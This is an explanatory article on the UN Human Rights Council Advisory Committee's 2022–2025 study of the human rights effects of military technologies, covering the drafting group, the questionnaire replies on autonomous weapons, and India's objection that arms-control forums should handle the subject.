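# The UN Human Rights Council Advisory Committee's drafting group and consultations on military technologies

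## The Council's request, the drafting group and the timetable

On 7 October 2022, the United Nations Human Rights Council, a Geneva-based body of 47 elected States, asked its Advisory Committee of 18 independent experts to study how "new and emerging technologies in the military domain" (NTMD) affect human rights. The term includes military uses of artificial intelligence, robotics, neurotechnology and biotechnology. A drafting group within the Committee worked on the study from February 2023. It prepared a questionnaire, heard from outside experts and States, and produced report A/HRC/60/63, dated 14 July 2025. States disagreed from the start about whether the Council should deal with the subject, since arms-control bodies were already discussing parts of it.

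### What the Advisory Committee does

The Committee serves as the Council's think tank, writing studies at its request, and usually meets twice a year. Its members are unpaid and serve in a personal capacity, but States nominate them and the Council elects them, normally for three years, with seats spread across the UN's regional groups. Elections can have little competition. Four terms ended in September 2024, and the Council's published list for that year had four candidates, including Brazil's nominee, Alessandra Devulsky, all of whom took seats.

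The Council held a larger election at its 51st session, where it also requested the military study. The Universal Rights Group's *Report on the 51st session of the Human Rights Council* lists nine successful candidates from Algeria, Angola, the Bahamas, Brazil, China, Qatar, Slovenia, Spain and Uruguay. Seven of them later worked on the study.

The Committee can suggest topics, but it needs the Council's approval before it starts on one. In September 2021 its head at the time, Ajai Malhotra of India, told the Council that the Committee had received no new assignment since 2020. Military technology was one of the topics the Committee was considering. Panama was interested, and Egypt wanted any such study limited to the civilian field, according to the Geneva Centre's *Interactive dialogue with the Human Rights Council Advisory Committee* (2021).

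A first written proposal followed in February 2022, annexed to the UN Human Rights Council Advisory Committee's *Report of the Advisory Committee on its 27th session* (2022). Six months later the Committee submitted a revised version, included in its *Report of the Advisory Committee on its twenty-eighth session* (2022). The revised proposal covered only military technology used outside armed conflict, namely in policing, at borders, and against organised crime and terrorism. One of its examples was the European border agency Frontex, which had tested military-grade drones to spot and intercept boats carrying migrants. On war itself, the proposal referred to work already under way in the Group of Governmental Experts, where States negotiate on lethal autonomous weapons systems under an arms treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

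The Council took up the idea two months later but dropped the limit, so its resolution is not confined to policing or peacetime. The preamble cites the Geneva Conventions, the core treaties on the conduct of war. The study therefore extended to matters that the Committee's proposal had largely left to the CCW group, and several States objected to this.

### Resolution 51/22

Austria and Panama were the main sponsors. Costa Rica, Ecuador, Peru and Uruguay joined them on the draft of 30 September 2022, and none of the six was a member of the Council at the time. According to the UN Human Rights Council's *Summary record of the 42nd meeting* (2022), the sponsors held four rounds of informal consultations, and seven more States joined the sponsors. The study had no budget of its own.

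The Council adopted the resolution without a vote, but several states had reservations. Russia, attending as an observer, had proposed three amendments. It withdrew them after the sponsors met some of its concerns, but still distanced itself from the consensus. India, Poland and the United Kingdom questioned whether the Council was the right forum but did not request a vote. France announced that it would abstain, although no vote was held.

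In the adopted text the UN Human Rights Council asked the Committee for a study of the human rights implications of NTMD, to be ready for the Council's 60th session. It also told the Committee whom to consult and whose earlier work to use:

- States, and international and regional organisations;
- UN agencies, funds and programmes, and the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR);
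- the Council's special procedures, who are independent experts with a mandate on one theme or country, and the treaty bodies, which monitor how States apply the human rights treaties;
- national human rights institutions, which are public bodies that States set up, but that act independently of them, to protect rights at home;
- civil society, companies, universities and "multi-stakeholder initiatives";
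- "other relevant stakeholders".

The list expressly includes civil society, and the preamble welcomes its part in raising awareness of the subject. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is not named, which is a noticeable gap because it is the organisation most closely associated with international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. The last item on the list is open-ended, however, so the ICRC was not excluded.

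In the draft, the UN Human Rights Council's *Human rights implications of new and emerging technologies in the military domain* (2022), the Committee was to take into account "ongoing discussions about the applicable legal framework". The adopted text changed this to "ongoing discussions within the United Nations system". The sponsors made the same change in a matching paragraph of the preamble, which had referred to discussions "in the field of international humanitarian law". The new wording directs the Committee to the forums where States and officials meet rather than to the legal question of which rules govern these technologies. India's statement that day counted the CCW group among those forums. Nobody explained the change in the adoption debate.

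The debate does account for some other edits. Russia said that the sponsors had addressed its concerns about the sixth, seventh and eighth paragraphs of the preamble, and a comparison of the two texts shows what moved:

- The sixth paragraph encourages businesses to follow the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. It lost a passage that singled out companies designing, making, buying or selling military technology.
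- The seventh had stressed "the importance of human decision-making over the use of force". The adopted version keeps only the idea that a human must remain central.
- The eighth had warned in particular about "certain forms of automated decision-making". It now refers to data sets, algorithms and machine learning.

Mexico said it would have preferred the seventh paragraph to keep a reference to meaningful human control, the still undefined standard that people must keep real control over the use of force. The draft of 30 September already lacks those exact words, so the negotiators had probably removed them earlier. The edits are all in the preamble and did not restrict what the Committee could study, but they show that human control over weapons was contested before the drafting group existed.

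### The drafting group

A drafting group consists of the Committee members who prepare one study. Its Chair runs the group, and its Rapporteur presents the text. Buhm-Suk Baek of the Republic of Korea chaired this group, and Javier Palummo of Uruguay was its Rapporteur. Both held those posts from the earliest published list to the final report.

Eight other members appear in every list: Nadia Amal Bernoussi (Morocco), Milena Costas Trascasas (Spain), Jewel Major (Bahamas), Vasilka Sancin (Slovenia), Vassilis Tzevelekos (Greece), Catherine Van de Heyning (Belgium), Frans Viljoen (South Africa) and Yue Zhang (China). The membership beyond these ten changed from list to list.

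| Date of list | Members | Members besides the constant ten |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 12 | Aldo de Campos Costa, Ajai Malhotra |
| February 2024 | 14 | Rabah Boudache, de Campos Costa, Riva Ganguly Das, Patrycja Sasnal |
| November 2024 | 13 | Boudache, Ganguly Das, Sasnal |
| February 2025 | 14 | Boudache, Alessandra Devulsky, Ganguly Das, Sasnal |
| July 2025 (final report) | 11 | Devulsky |

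The UN Human Rights Council Advisory Committee's *Provisional agenda and annotations* (2023) contains the first list of the drafting group's members. Malhotra's term on the Committee ended that September, and the group had grown to 14 by the time of the Committee's *Report of the Advisory Committee on its thirty-first session* (2024). De Campos Costa, a Brazilian whose term ended in September 2024, is no longer listed in the Committee's *Provisional agenda and annotations* (2024), issued that November. Devulsky, also Brazilian, had joined by January 2025.

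In its final report, the UN Human Rights Council Advisory Committee (2025) named eleven drafters and dropped Boudache, Ganguly Das and Sasnal from the list without giving a reason. Their published terms all ran past the date of the report, so expired terms do not explain the omission.

Baek had been Rapporteur of the whole Committee in August 2022, when it sent the Council its narrower proposal. While the military study was in progress, he also became Rapporteur of a second study, on artificial intelligence and good governance, whose drafting group Sancin chaired. Palummo had sat on the Committee's Working Group on Communications, the five members who assess complaints sent to the Council, until he resigned in November 2023. The Committee elected him its Chair in February 2024. For the following year, which covered the first full draft, he was responsible for presenting the study to the Committee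 while also chairing it.

Other members had recent experience of technology studies. Costas Trascasas was Rapporteur and Tzevelekos was Chair of the Committee's study on neurotechnology. Tzevelekos had also been a member of the Council of Europe's committee for the prevention of torture since December 2023. Sasnal, a Polish member, was the Committee's Chair in September 2022 and presented its annual report to the Council that month, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Holds Interactive Dialogue with its Advisory Committee* (2022). She was also Rapporteur of a study on climate technologies. None of these posts was in arms control. Russia had told the Council that it lacked the expertise for disarmament questions, and the group's membership did little to answer that complaint, though its brief was human rights, not weapons policy.

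By February 2025 the Committee was working on five studies, and Baek, Devulsky, Major, Sasnal and Tzevelekos were in the drafting groups for all five.

### From first meeting to final report

The work ran through five Committee sessions before it reached the Council. "Action" is the Committee's word for a formal decision.

| Session | Dates | Decision or step |
|---|---|---|
| 29th | February 2023 | Formed the drafting group; asked it for an outline and a draft questionnaire |
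| 30th | 7–11 August 2023 | Took note of both; decided to send out the questionnaire, with replies due by 30 November 2023 |
| 31st | 19–23 February 2024 | Considered the replies; asked for a preliminary draft (action 31/2) |
| 32nd | 16–20 December 2024 | Took note of the preliminary draft; asked for a draft report |
| 33rd | 17–21 February 2025 | Took note of the draft report; ordered a final text and its approval by electronic circulation (action 33/1) |
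| Council's 60th | 8 September–3 October 2025 | Session for which the Committee submitted A/HRC/60/63 |

The UN Human Rights Council Advisory Committee's *Provisional agenda and annotations* (2025) gives the fullest account of the early steps. The questionnaire went out with a note verbale, a formal diplomatic note, to the categories of recipients listed in the resolution. Outside experts had already spoken at the 30th session. One of them was Erica Harper, head of research at the Geneva Academy, an institute for humanitarian and human rights law. She spoke about the risks of using military technologies in other settings and the need to regulate them, according to the Academy's *Our Expert Inputs UN Discussion on the Regulation of Emerging Military Technologies* (2023).

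When the Committee discussed the replies on 20 February 2024, there was no draft to debate yet. Five Committee members spoke, but only one State, India, did. In action 31/2, adopted three days later, the Committee requested a draft by the 32nd session and encouraged stakeholders to keep contributing, so the consultation continued after the November deadline.

The 32nd session was postponed from August to December 2024, so more than a year passed between the deadline for replies and the session that took up the first draft. The group also had only about two months between the preliminary draft and the draft report, instead of the roughly six on the original calendar. States were more active once there was a text. India, for example, delivered its comments on the opening day (Permanent Mission of India, Geneva, *Statement by India at the 32nd session*, 2024).

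Palummo presented the draft report on 18 February 2025, and Committee members and States responded. The UN Human Rights Council Advisory Committee's *Report of the Advisory Committee on its thirty-third session* (2025) contains the text of action 33/1, which the Committee adopted without a vote on 21 February. The Committee told the drafting group to finalise the report in the light of the discussion and then circulate it electronically to all Committee members for approval. It made no provision for another public reading. States could see the draft in February and the finished report in the summer, but not the revisions made in between.

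Much of the earlier work had also happened in private. Across all its subjects, the Committee held 17 closed meetings and three public ones at its 31st session, and 18 closed and seven public at its 33rd. Its session reports list who spoke in the public discussion of the military study but do not summarise what they said. Readers therefore have to follow the argument through the written replies, statements that States published themselves, and the successive drafts.

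The Committee had offered to deliver its narrower study at the Council's 57th or 58th session, after working on it at these same five Committee sessions. The Council's later deadline left time for the delay in 2024, and the final report is dated 14 July 2025, eight weeks before the 60th session opened.

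## The questionnaire and the case for applying human rights law

The UN Human Rights Council Advisory Committee gave respondents at most 16 weeks to answer the questionnaire, from the end of its August 2023 session to the November deadline. It addressed the questionnaire to every group named in the Council's resolution but left out the open-ended last category, "other relevant stakeholders", which most clearly covered the ICRC. The omission probably made little difference, because the UN human rights office also published a call for input on its website.

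### What the questionnaire asked

The questionnaire had at least 27 questions. Two respondents numbered their answers, which show what six of the questions were about but not how the Committee worded them. The Digital Rights Alliance, a network of national human rights institutions in 24 countries, submitted *Protecting Human Rights from Military Technologies* (2023). The Australian Human Rights Commission, a member of the network, submitted *Human Rights and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2023). Both replies are dated the day of the deadline.

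| Question | Subject, inferred from the answers | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which international law applies to NTMD, and how | Both |
| 2 | How to promote international cooperation and effective regulation | Both |
| 4 | The human rights challenges that NTMD raise | Both |
| 6 | How to protect equality and non-discrimination in design and use | Alliance |
| 17 | What national human rights institutions have done on the subject | Both |
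| 27 | Whether existing law and policy protect human rights well enough | Both |

Question 17 was probably for national institutions only, since both respondents answered it by describing their own work. The Australian Commission, for example, described a June 2023 speech in which one of its commissioners, Lorraine Finlay, called for urgent regulation of autonomous weapons. Other groups may have had their own questions. Privacy International's *PI submission on human rights implications of new and emerging technologies*, which summarises a third reply, covers the responsibilities of companies and the role of civil society.

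### Who replied

The UN Human Rights Council Advisory Committee counted 22 replies to the questionnaire in its final report. It didn't break them down by type of respondent and referred readers to a web page. It mentioned contributions from stakeholders separately, so the figure may not cover everything the drafting group received. The questionnaire had many addressees, and even if all 22 replies had come from States, only about one in nine of the UN's 193 member States would have answered.

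Some States replied, as the UN Human Rights Council Advisory Committee in February 2024 welcomed input from "States and other stakeholders", without naming any of them. No written reply has been found from any State, the ICRC, the advocacy group Human Rights Watch, or Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons. The three organisations may still have replied.

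The final report cites the ICRC several times, but the publications it cites were written for other purposes. The work of Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots reached the Committee at least indirectly, because the Australian Commission cited it in its footnotes.

The three known replies all favour more regulation, so they are a poor guide to the range of opinion among the 22. Two of them also share an author, because the Australian Commission and the Danish Institute for Human Rights did most of the drafting for the Alliance. The only known dissent from this stage was spoken, in *Statement by India at the 31st session* (Permanent Mission of India, Geneva, 2024). The delegate thanked the Committee for its advice in general before turning to India's reservations about this subject.

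### Military technology in civilian hands

Privacy International, a London-based group that campaigns on surveillance, made the broadest argument. It observed that governments increasingly use the same technologies, such as facial recognition, data analytics and drones, for military and civilian purposes, and that technologies, especially surveillance tools, move in both directions between the two. Many of these systems use large amounts of personal data, so Privacy International focused on the right to privacy and on gaps in the domestic laws that should protect it. It was also concerned that public-private partnerships were combining private capital with defence funding in ways that raise problems of democratic accountability, and it asked for more transparency and regulation.

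This argument does not depend on how human rights law applies in war. When police use facial recognition in peacetime, human rights law governs this use and the law of armed conflict does not apply. A government that checked such a system only against the law of armed conflict, because an army bought it first, would miss its later use by police. The argument therefore fits the study on policing and borders that the Committee had first proposed. It is less useful for showing what human rights law adds on the battlefield.

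The Digital Rights Alliance made a similar argument about weapons. It expected autonomous weapons to spread to policing, border control and prisons as civilian security becomes more militarised. There they would have to comply with human rights law, refugee law, tort law and the rules on corporate liability. The Alliance gave no example of a police force or border agency using such a weapon, but it did have evidence that States increasingly use algorithms in law enforcement and national security.

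The Alliance also held that States' human rights obligations apply well before anyone uses a weapon, when they decide to fund the development of a technology or buy it from a company. This would bring research contracts, procurement and the companies involved within the scope of the study.

### What human rights law adds in war

More contentiously, the Alliance claimed that human rights law should also shape the debate about armed conflict. It warned that a discussion confined to *jus in bello*, the rules on how parties fight, could lower the legal standard for autonomous weapons.

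The law of armed conflict and human rights law set different standards for killing. The law of armed conflict allows soldiers to attack enemy fighters, and it tolerates civilian deaths that are not excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Under human rights law, police may kill only when they have no other way to protect life. The Alliance described necessity in terms close to the police standard, requiring that there be no other means of removing the threat and that the force used be the minimum that is reasonable. It doubted that autonomous weapons could meet this test in war or policing. But soldiers attacking enemy fighters do not generally have to meet it, and the Alliance did not explain how the two standards would combine in a battle.

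The Alliance also wrongly cited Article 1 of Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, as a call on States to give full effect to human rights law. The article commits States to respect the Protocol itself, which is a treaty on armed conflict. There are better authorities for applying human rights law in war, but the error weakens a submission on that question.

The Australian Human Rights Commission went further and argued that the use of autonomous weapons "directly conflicts with the right to life". Like the Alliance, it cited General Comment No. 36 by the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights. The Committee calls life the supreme right, which States may not suspend even in war. But the treaty prohibits only arbitrary killing, and the Committee accepts that killing in line with the law of armed conflict is generally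 not arbitrary. To establish a direct conflict, the Commission therefore needed to show that autonomous weapons cannot comply with the law of armed conflict, or that killing by machine is arbitrary for some other reason.

The Commission tried to do both through proportionality, the rule against attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm. Its technical argument was that nobody can program AI to assess the endless range of situations in a war zone, so an autonomous weapon could not judge proportionality accurately or call off an attack when it should. The Commission cited a 2012 Human Rights Watch report for this. The report was already old evidence in 2023 for a claim about what AI "currently" cannot do, and better technology could overturn that claim. Greater accuracy would not answer the Commission's moral argument, which was that AI cannot understand the value of a human life and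 so cannot weigh one at all.

Both replies pointed to Libya and Ukraine as places where autonomous weapons were already in use. The evidence is less clear than they suggested:

- In Libya, drones reportedly attacked retreating fighters without needing a data link to an operator. One of the press articles that the Commission cited has a more cautious headline, that the drone "may have" acted on its own.
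- In Ukraine, the Commission's example was the POM-3, a Russian landmine that detects movement with a seismic sensor. Elsewhere in the same submission, it wrote that autonomous weapons rely on AI and facial recognition, which does not describe a mine of this kind.

The underlying difficulty is defining the weapons. Both respondents meant weapons that independently select and attack targets, but both also listed uncrewed aircraft, ships and ground vehicles as examples, although people operate many of these remotely. The Alliance acknowledged that most current systems are not fully autonomous and that a human usually intervenes, even if only to switch the weapon on.

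### Bias and human oversight

The evidence on discrimination was firmer. Both replies noted that several facial recognition products work better on light-skinned and masculine faces, and often fail to recognise women, people of colour and people with disabilities. In a weapon, such an error could mean attacking the wrong person. The Alliance added that several military technologies already use facial recognition, and that the harm could grow if police then used them in areas where vulnerable groups live. The studies cited by the Commission found this fault in recognition software. They did not test weapons, so they do not show how often it would lead to a wrongful attack.

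The Alliance's main safeguard was an "informed human in the loop", meaning someone who oversees the system, has training in the flaws of its data and algorithms, and feels free to question its output. The Alliance considered this insufficient on its own, and wanted States to ask whether they should automate a given function at all.

The Commission recommended that people actively oversee every military technology that makes critical decisions that could harm someone, and that international law ban any technology operating without human oversight or engagement. Its last recommendation was softer, saying that States should regulate autonomous weapons and prohibit them where they are incompatible with human rights law. The Alliance called for a "full ban", but only where the technology is incompatible with international law. Such a ban leaves the main dispute open, because States that develop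 these weapons can reply that theirs are compatible. The Commission's test of human oversight is easier to apply, although it would still need a definition of how much oversight is enough.

### Responsibility and the lack of a specific treaty

The Alliance's other main reason for a ban was what it called a responsibility gap. Courts can punish individuals for war crimes, and victims have a right to a remedy, but punishment and remedies usually depend on linking the harm to someone's decision. If a weapon chose the target, that link may be hard to prove. The Alliance asked the Committee to consider who should be liable and to address companies specifically, since contracts can make it unclear whether a company or the State is responsible.

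In 2019 the Group of Governmental Experts had already adopted 11 guiding principles, one of which is that humans remain responsible because accountability cannot pass to machines. The Australian Commission listed the principles in its reply but thought them of limited use because nobody can enforce them. They also don't answer the Alliance's question of which human is responsible.

The Commission's broader complaint was that, although human rights law may apply, no international law specifically and adequately covers the use of autonomous weapons in conflict. It doubted that the existing forum, the CCW, would soon produce rules written for these weapons. The CCW had 126 States parties, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, but several important States were outside it. The experts had agreed on nothing beyond the guiding principles, and talks had stalled again that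 same month.

Other bodies had been more active. In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC jointly called for new rules on autonomous weapons, and on 1 November the General Assembly's disarmament committee adopted its first resolution on the subject. The Commission welcomed both but still found progress slow. Christof Heyns, a UN expert on unlawful killings, had asked States for national moratoria on such weapons in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council, nine years before the Council requested this study.

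The Alliance acknowledged that its approach had limits, because human rights law works best when States comply with it. It expected that some States might develop autonomous weapons regardless, as has happened with nuclear weapons, and that armed groups might obtain them too.

### The proposal for a Special Rapporteur

Both national institutions that replied asked the UN to create a Special Rapporteur, an independent expert who investigates a subject and reports publicly on it. They gave the post the same awkward title, "Special Rapporteur on New and Emerging Military Technologies in the Military Domain". Given the shared drafting, the two requests count as a single proposal.

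The reasoning began with Article 36 of Protocol I, which requires States to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. States carry out these reviews themselves and do not have to publish the results, and no outside body enforces the duty. The Australian Human Rights Commission noted that a State at war may see little benefit in examining its new weapons closely. Existing UN experts had occasionally addressed autonomous weapons, but their mandates covered many other subjects. A dedicated expert could give priority to investigating the development and use of these weapons, and report publicly.

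A Special Rapporteur would be quicker to establish than a treaty, since the Council can create the post by resolution. But the expert could not force a government to hand over a weapons review, and would depend on much the same good faith that the Commission found lacking in Article 36. The expert could still draw more attention to the subject and collect evidence from other sources. The Digital Rights Alliance seems to have wanted something stronger as well, because it thought an independent international board would probably have to audit algorithmic military systems. It did not say who would set up the board or how inspectors would gain access.

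### Erica Harper's evidence

Harper spoke to the Committee in August 2023, before the questionnaire went out, and described the problem much as Privacy International later did. She disputed that the technologies are new. Armed forces were experimenting with neuro-weapons in the 1950s, she said, and the change is the addition of AI and machine learning to existing tools. She also denied that the technologies are purely military. Neurotechnology began in medicine, and developers have adapted predictive algorithms from other fields for use in autonomous weapons.

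According to the Geneva Academy, Harper said that private companies had replaced armed forces as the main drivers of development. This had lowered costs enough for armed groups and private military companies to afford military-grade drones and headsets that stimulate the brain. Police and surveillance agencies were adopting the technologies too. A rule addressed only to regular armies would therefore not cover many of the users.

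Her answer combined human rights standards, AI law, trade controls, self-regulation by companies and international oversight bodies, with human rights as the guiding principle. She acknowledged that it is hard to separate harmless uses from weaponised ones. This is an especially serious problem for trade controls, which have to specify what an exporter may sell.

The UN Human Rights Council Advisory Committee's reports list no outside experts among the speakers on the study in February 2024 or February 2025. But the Committee heard outside panellists on plastic pollution and on AI in government in the same week of February 2025.

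### The Moroccan conference

Morocco's Royal Institute for Strategic Studies (IRES) held a conference on military technologies and human rights on 20 November 2024, less than four weeks before the Committee took up the preliminary draft. The final report cites IRES's summary of the proceedings, *Emerging Military Technologies vis-a-vis Human Rights Concerns* (2024).

The conference programme lists two members of the drafting group. Palummo, the study's Rapporteur, was to speak in the session on law and ethics in wartime, and Bernoussi was to chair it. Both were also due to join the closing panel. IRES's *Emerging Military Technologies vis-à-vis Human Rights Concerns*, the institute's web page on the event, confirms that Palummo attended. But IRES organised the conference and did not present it as a consultation by the Committee. The citation is weaker as independent support because the study's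 own Rapporteur took part in the event.

The conference also had a national purpose. The closing panel was about how Morocco could "embrace new military technologies while upholding human rights", and the country had passed a law in 2020 to build up its defence industry. Attendees included police and defence officials, the head of Morocco's national human rights institution and researchers from European think tanks. The programme lists no speaker from a campaign group.

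The summary does include an argument missing from the three known replies. According to IRES, the United States, the United Kingdom, Russia and South Korea maintain that military AI could improve compliance with the law of armed conflict, because it is more precise and avoids mistakes that people make when tired or emotional. The Alliance had treated human emotion as a protection, since people have compassion and intuition that algorithms lack. The same soldier can be compassionate and also make mistakes when tired or emotional, so general claims about human nature will not settle whether military AI would improve compliance.

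IRES traced this disagreement to the legal question of whether the law of armed conflict is concerned only with results or also requires a human to take part in the decision. If only results count, there is a strong case that a weapon is lawful when it harms fewer civilians than a soldier would, but if the law also requires human judgment, greater accuracy is not enough to make the weapon lawful.

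Participants proposed a binding treaty against "advanced military weaponry", a UN commission to monitor the ethical use of military technology, and a new protocol to the Geneva Conventions with explicit rules on human oversight. They also wanted the International Criminal Court to have more capacity to prosecute people who use such weapons unlawfully. Despite the conference's title, most of the legal proposals concerned the law of armed conflict, arms control or criminal law, and none gave the Human Rights Council a role.

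## The objection that the subject belongs in arms-control talks

Several States doubted in 2022 that the Human Rights Council was the right place for this subject, but only India is known to have kept objecting while the Committee was writing. India told the Committee twice, and the Council once, that the subject belonged under the CCW, where the Group of Governmental Experts was already working on autonomous weapons.

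### Who spoke at the public meetings

Few States spoke about the study in public. India was the only one to speak in February 2024, and the UN Human Rights Council Advisory Committee noted the views of "one State" in its decision. India spoke again in December 2024, but others may have spoken too, since no list of speakers is available for that session.

When Palummo presented the draft report in February 2025, the UN Human Rights Council Advisory Committee listed Panama and Austria, the main sponsors of the Council's resolution, as speakers. India had spoken on the session's agenda the day before but is not on the list for this item. The text of Panama's and Austria's statements is not available. They probably supported the study, since they had asked for it, but it is unclear whether they answered India.

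Neither February list includes a non-governmental organisation under military technology, so no campaign group was there to contest India's argument in public. Such groups could take part in the Committee's sessions, and the Center for International Environmental Law spoke on both disinformation and plastic pollution the same week in 2025.

### India's argument

India's case started with a legal argument. In February 2024 its delegate, Kshitij Tyagi, said that international humanitarian law, "and not the law of human rights", applies to the military domain, according to the Permanent Mission of India, Geneva. He reasoned that humanitarian law already balances humanitarian needs against military necessity. This is a serious point, because the Council could reach conclusions that no army at war would follow if it judged battlefield weapons by the stricter standard that applies to police.

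India also called the subject too broad and highly technical, and wanted the CCW to handle many parts of it, including human control. The main support for this argument is the CCW's membership. The Permanent Representation of the Netherlands, in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, counted 128 parties, including all major military powers, and described the Convention as based on humanitarian law. Those powers would have to change their weapons programmes if new rules required it. The Council cannot make binding law, and India said that a second discussion in the Council would duplicate the experts' work and damage it.

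India's remaining concern was the effect on negotiations. India said that the technologies have beneficial uses, so the Council should not stigmatise them or prejudge what other forums might decide. It did not elaborate, but one risk is that a government that has publicly called a weapon a human rights violation will find it harder to accept a compromise that permits the weapon under certain conditions.

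The Permanent Mission of India in Geneva published a second version of the argument in December 2024. It then made the argument more briefly at the Council in its *Statement by India under Agenda Item 5* (2025).

| Point | February 2024 | December 2024 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Humanitarian law, not human rights law, applies to the military domain | Humanitarian law, not human rights law, governs the technologies' use in the military domain | Same as December 2024 |
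| Breadth | "Too broad" | "Exceedingly broad" | No complaint |
| Council's mandate | The subject is "extraneous" to it | Not raised | Not raised |
| Duplication | Would be detrimental to the experts' efforts | May undermine the experts' work | Says only that the CCW and other forums are dealing with the subject |
| Stigma and prejudgement | Raises both | Raises both | Raises neither |

The cuts in September 2025 may mean little, because the report was finished by then and there was no point in asking its drafters to be careful. That does not explain why India dropped its claim about the mandate, since the Committee was still drafting at the time. India gave no reason, but the claim was a weak one to make to the Committee, which was working on the Council's own instructions. The remaining claim, that forums like the CCW are "better suited" to the subject, does not rule out some work by the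 Council.

The change in the legal wording could matter more, because a claim about how armed forces use a technology does not obviously cover developing it, buying it or collecting data for it. India may not have intended that limit, since it still asked for the whole subject to be moved elsewhere.

### Whether human rights law applies in war

The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, rejected a claim very close to India's in its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. Some States had argued that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects the right to life, was meant for peacetime, and that only the law of armed conflict governed killing in hostilities. The Court answered that the Covenant still protects people in war, and that States may suspend some of its provisions in an emergency but not the right to life.

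But the Court held that in hostilities humanitarian law, as the *lex specialis* (the more specific rule), decides which killings are arbitrary. If an autonomous weapon kills an enemy soldier in an attack that complies with humanitarian law, then on the Court's reasoning the right to life gives no separate ground for calling that killing unlawful. India is therefore largely right about the case most people have in mind when they discuss these weapons.

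The Court took a wider view in its 2004 opinion on the wall that Israel was building in occupied Palestinian territory. It said that some rights may be matters only of humanitarian law, some only of human rights law, and others of both, but it did not say which rights belong in which group. The Court repeated the passage in 2005 in its judgment in a case between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. Unlike the advisory opinions, that judgment was binding on the two parties.

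Israel and the United States are the best-known dissenters. In 2004, Israel argued that human rights treaties protect citizens from their own government in peacetime, and that humanitarian law protects people in a conflict like the one in the West Bank and Gaza. The United States has long denied that the Covenant binds it outside its own territory, but its position on war is more moderate than India's. In a 2011 report to the UN Human Rights Committee, it accepted that war does not suspend the Covenant for matters within its scope, and said that the rules for hostilities are typically found in humanitarian law.

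Human rights law is harder to apply when a State acts outside its own territory. The International Court of Justice held in 2004 that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights covers what a State does abroad when it exercises jurisdiction there, but that case concerned occupied territory that Israel had controlled for decades. A State that sends a drone over land it does not control has a much stronger argument that it owes the people below no duties under the treaty.

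The final report of the UN Human Rights Council Advisory Committee agrees with the Court but makes little use of its opinion. It states that human rights law applies in peace and in armed conflict, and lists protections that States may not suspend, including the right to life and the bans on slavery and ill-treatment. It also calls humanitarian law fundamental and describes the bodies of law as complementary. The section on applicable law cites the 1996 opinion only to show that humanitarian law covers all weapons, including future ones. For human rights law, it relies on UN guidance and the Human Rights Committee's general comments, and so misses an opportunity to use the opinion's most direct answer to India. The section also does not explain what should happen when the two bodies of law set different standards for the same killing.

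The Committee's position is stronger for activities outside the attack itself. In *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism*, Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta (2026) argued that a government engages the rights to privacy and non-discrimination when, for example, it uses mass surveillance to build training data or biometric registration to fill a target list, whether or not anyone later uses the system in a war. They said the same of research and procurement, which are ordinary government decisions. Humanitarian law has some rules for this stage, notably the duty to review new weapons, but it was not written to regulate a government's everyday handling of personal data.

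### How far the study duplicates the CCW's work

The expert group has a much narrower subject than the study. The UN agenda for its 2026 session covers only "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapon systems". In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked the group to delete the word "lethal" from the draft description of these weapons, as many States and observers had also requested. Human Rights Watch was also concerned that the word "identify" could narrow the description further.

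The study goes well beyond weapons, as the UN Human Rights Council Advisory Committee pointed out. Its section on AI covers intelligence analysis, logistics and battlefield decisions, as well as the energy, nickel, cobalt and graphite that AI uses. The Committee used "military domain" to mean the work of the armed forces and defence-related activities, including those of security forces.

India's complaint about breadth is fair on this evidence. The Committee acknowledged that the categories are hard to define precisely, and one report can't say much about each of them. But the broader the study, the less of it can duplicate talks on a single class of weapon. The overlap is in autonomous weapons and human control, the only aspect India named in all three statements. The Committee's narrower 2022 proposal would have avoided most of that overlap.

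The two bodies could still ask different questions about autonomous weapons. The Committee's report notes that the expert group has reaffirmed that humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons. The group's 2026 agenda provides for "legal, military, and technological" expertise, which could include human rights lawyers but does not require them. Raja (2025) reports in *HRC’s “think tank” holds its 33rd session from 17 to 21 February* that the Committee's draft report found that no international standards spelled out what existing human rights law requires of States and others in this area, and that most countries had no laws or policies to guide developers. Setting out those requirements is ordinary work for a human rights body and would not require the Council to negotiate a weapons treaty.

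The CCW was not the only forum discussing autonomous weapons. In May 2025, 96 States attended consultations in New York that the General Assembly had requested, according to Stop Killer Robots' *UN General Assembly informal consultations in New York*. The chair of the CCW group briefed that meeting, as Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) records, so the two forums could at least work together. India's own statements mention "multiple processes" in several forums. If those processes had not fatally undermined the CCW, an advisory study seems unlikely to do so.

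The fear of prejudgement is also hard to sustain as a formal matter. The CCW decides by consensus, so India or any other party can block a rule it dislikes, whatever the Council's experts have written. The study could still influence opinion, and the Committee's treatment of the technologies was mixed:

- It acknowledged that AI can process information quickly and may outperform human reasoning in some high-pressure situations.
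- On a ban on autonomous weapons, it gave both the supporters' argument from "the principles of humanity" and the replies of those who prefer regulation or doubt that the principle has legal force.
- But it also warned that military use of new technologies in general risks dehumanising the use of force. That is a sweeping thing to write about a category that includes logistics software, and close to the stigma that India had complained about.

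### The Council's dialogue in September 2025

Far more States spoke when the Committee came before the Council on 25 September 2025. UN Web TV's *27th Meeting* (2025) lists 20 countries speaking individually, as well as the European Union and the African Group. The 20 included Austria, as well as Poland and France, which had expressed reservations about the original resolution. China, Pakistan, Iran, Egypt, Brazil, the Republic of Korea and Switzerland also spoke. Seven non-governmental organisations took part, including Privacy International.

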